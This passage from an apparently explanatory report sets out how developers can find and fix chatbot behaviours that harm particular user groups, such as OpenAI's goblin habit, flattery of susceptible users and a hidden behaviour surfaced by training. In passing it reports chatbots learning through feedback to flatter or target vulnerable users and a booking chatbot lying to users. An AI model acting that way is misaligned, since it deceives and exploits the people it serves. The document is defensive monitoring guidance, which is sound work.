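A breakdown by group helped OpenAI trace a strange habit in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the chatbot's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Months later, staff found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other response.

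That group was easy to find because its members had chosen a setting. Susceptible users haven't done so, so the developer has to use the same kinds of groups as in a launch test, such as heavy users. The figures to watch are each group's average reward and rate of harmful replies, for both the current model and the fixed older version. If both figures rise in one group but stay flat in the others, someone should read that group's conversations immediately.

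The developer should also look at the worst-off few per cent of users, whatever group they belong to. Some users will look harmed by chance alone. Suppose 10,000 users each have ten conversations, the chatbot harms nobody, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of conversations. About 956 people would still have at least one flag, so the worst-off 2% would all seem to have been harmed. To check for this, the developer can pick the worst-off 2% from the first half of a month and measure their flag rate in the second half. If their flags were bad luck, the rate will fall back to about 1%. If it stays at 20%, the flags have a lasting cause, though it may only be that the detector keeps wrongly flagging the same users, such as novelists who write about murder.

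Tracking individual users can reveal changes that monthly totals hide. Phang and colleagues measured whether emotional signs became more or less common in each heavy user's conversations over time. For most users, these signs stayed level or declined, but for a few they increased. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot had caused the increase or something had happened in the person's life.

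Privacy rules can hide the smallest groups. The tool in *Clio* (2024) keeps a cluster of conversations only if it contains enough different accounts and enough conversations. If the minimum were 50 conversations, and the 75 harmful ones in the earlier example were split evenly between gambling, drinking and relationships, the tool would drop all three clusters. The developer can reduce this problem by analysing more conversations, or by grouping them by what the chatbot did wrong instead of by topic.

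### Retraining without a group

The other checks can show that a model treats some people worse, but not whose feedback taught it to. To identify the source, the developer can train one copy of the model without the suspected group's ratings and another without an equally large random set of ratings. If paired prompts show that only the first copy lacks the behaviour, the group's feedback probably caused it. The second copy is necessary because training runs differ by chance and removing any data may change the result.

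Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in simulation when they varied the share of users who wanted validation, but it is still a proposal for real products. When researchers removed the busiest raters from Chatbot Arena and Community Notes, they recalculated scores, which takes much less computation than retraining a model.

A developer who can't afford two more runs can estimate the influence of each rating. Let $m$ be the behaviour of interest, for instance the logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply to a test prompt, and let $\ell_i$ be the training loss on rated conversation $i$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that conversation changes $m$ by approximately

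$$\Delta m_i \approx -\eta\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the slopes with respect to the model's parameters. Adding up these changes over a group's conversations gives a rough estimate of the group's influence.

This estimate works best for a single short round of training. It doesn't account for how, over many rounds, the group's early ratings change which replies people see and rate later. It would probably also miss an effect like the one Clarke and colleagues found, in which adding clean data brought out a hidden behaviour. A developer should use the estimate to choose which group to remove in a real retraining run, and shouldn't conclude from the estimate alone that a group isn't responsible.

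### Delayed outcomes

Some harm shows only after weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed people's conversations with three chatbots and found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. A first-week average would have hidden this, as would a test that sends every model the same fixed prompts. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer follow-up questions when people reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness.

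The month-long trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes (Phang et al.) used questionnaires, which come much closer than minutes of use to measuring what a developer wants to know. But only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, despite a $100 payment, and those who fared worst may have been the most likely to drop out.

Users' later conversations are an easier source of evidence. Some of Claude's users came back and wrote that they regretted sending a message it had drafted, and a classifier can search for such remarks. It will find only part of the harm, because many people never come back to complain, and most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it.

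Simulating consequences, as Liang and colleagues did, is faster, but nobody has tested whether it would reveal a chatbot exploiting a minority of users. Immediate preferences are a poor substitute. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without a new safety feature for conversations in which risk builds up gradually, as one would expect from people who never need the feature.

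### Privacy

These checks work best with the conversations that people would most like to keep private. Automated analysis reduces the intrusion. Phang and colleagues' classifiers, for example, returned only categories, and the researchers neither read nor stored what people had written. They still had to link the results to accounts to follow people over time. Sharma and colleagues avoided such links by looking at each conversation separately, but a developer needs them to measure how the worst-off users fare.

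Automated summaries can also leak private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed this on a local copy of Clio, despite its layered protections. It makes sense to restrict access even to the summaries, to delete the links between results and accounts after a fixed period, and to ask for consent before anyone reads a conversation.

Monitoring only the conversations that users have agreed to share also leaves gaps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats. Someone who is ashamed of a relapse may well choose a temporary chat, so the developer should test that situation with invented conversations.

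Developers also need to keep monitoring results out of the chatbot's training. If a label such as "likely to reward flattery" ended up in users' stored profiles, it would give the model a very clear cue, and the next round of feedback training could teach the model to target those users more accurately.

### After a finding

The first step is to confirm the finding with paired prompts, which can take hours instead of weeks. Meanwhile, the developer should pause training on user feedback, because another round could strengthen the behaviour before the investigation is finished.

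If the harm is serious, the developer should next roll back to an earlier version. That version needs the same tests first because it may have the same problem, as the one OpenAI restored in April 2025 apparently did. Until a safe version is ready, the developer can send sensitive conversations to a safer model. OpenAI already does this, but it protects only people whose conversations look sensitive. A sudden change can also upset users, so the developer should tell them what is changing and why. In a survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the chatbot's voice or personality changed.

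Then the developer has to find and remove the signal that taught the model the behaviour. In the goblin case, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward for a nerdy style scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but goblins had also become more common in replies without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. After retiring the personality, OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

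That was too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The goblins came back, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool. A developer who removes a harmful signal should therefore check every model already in training, and any of the old model's replies that ended up in other training data. Removing the signal may also remove useful behaviour. If the same feedback taught the chatbot to adapt recipes to allergies, the developer will have to reteach that another way.

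Finally, the developer has to retest, starting with the prompts that exposed the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6% between the August and October 2025 versions, and in those about mental health from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI notes that error rates on these tests don't represent average use, so the developer also has to measure ordinary conversations again.

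The retest also needs cues and topics that the repair did not use. A model may have learned to be careful with users whose profiles describe them as dependent, but still flatter users who only sound dependent. If the repair used a filter, the reviewers should look for milder versions of the old behaviour, since the booking chatbot replaced its lies with discouragement. The retest needs the same sample sizes as the original search, but every conversation has to come from the affected group.
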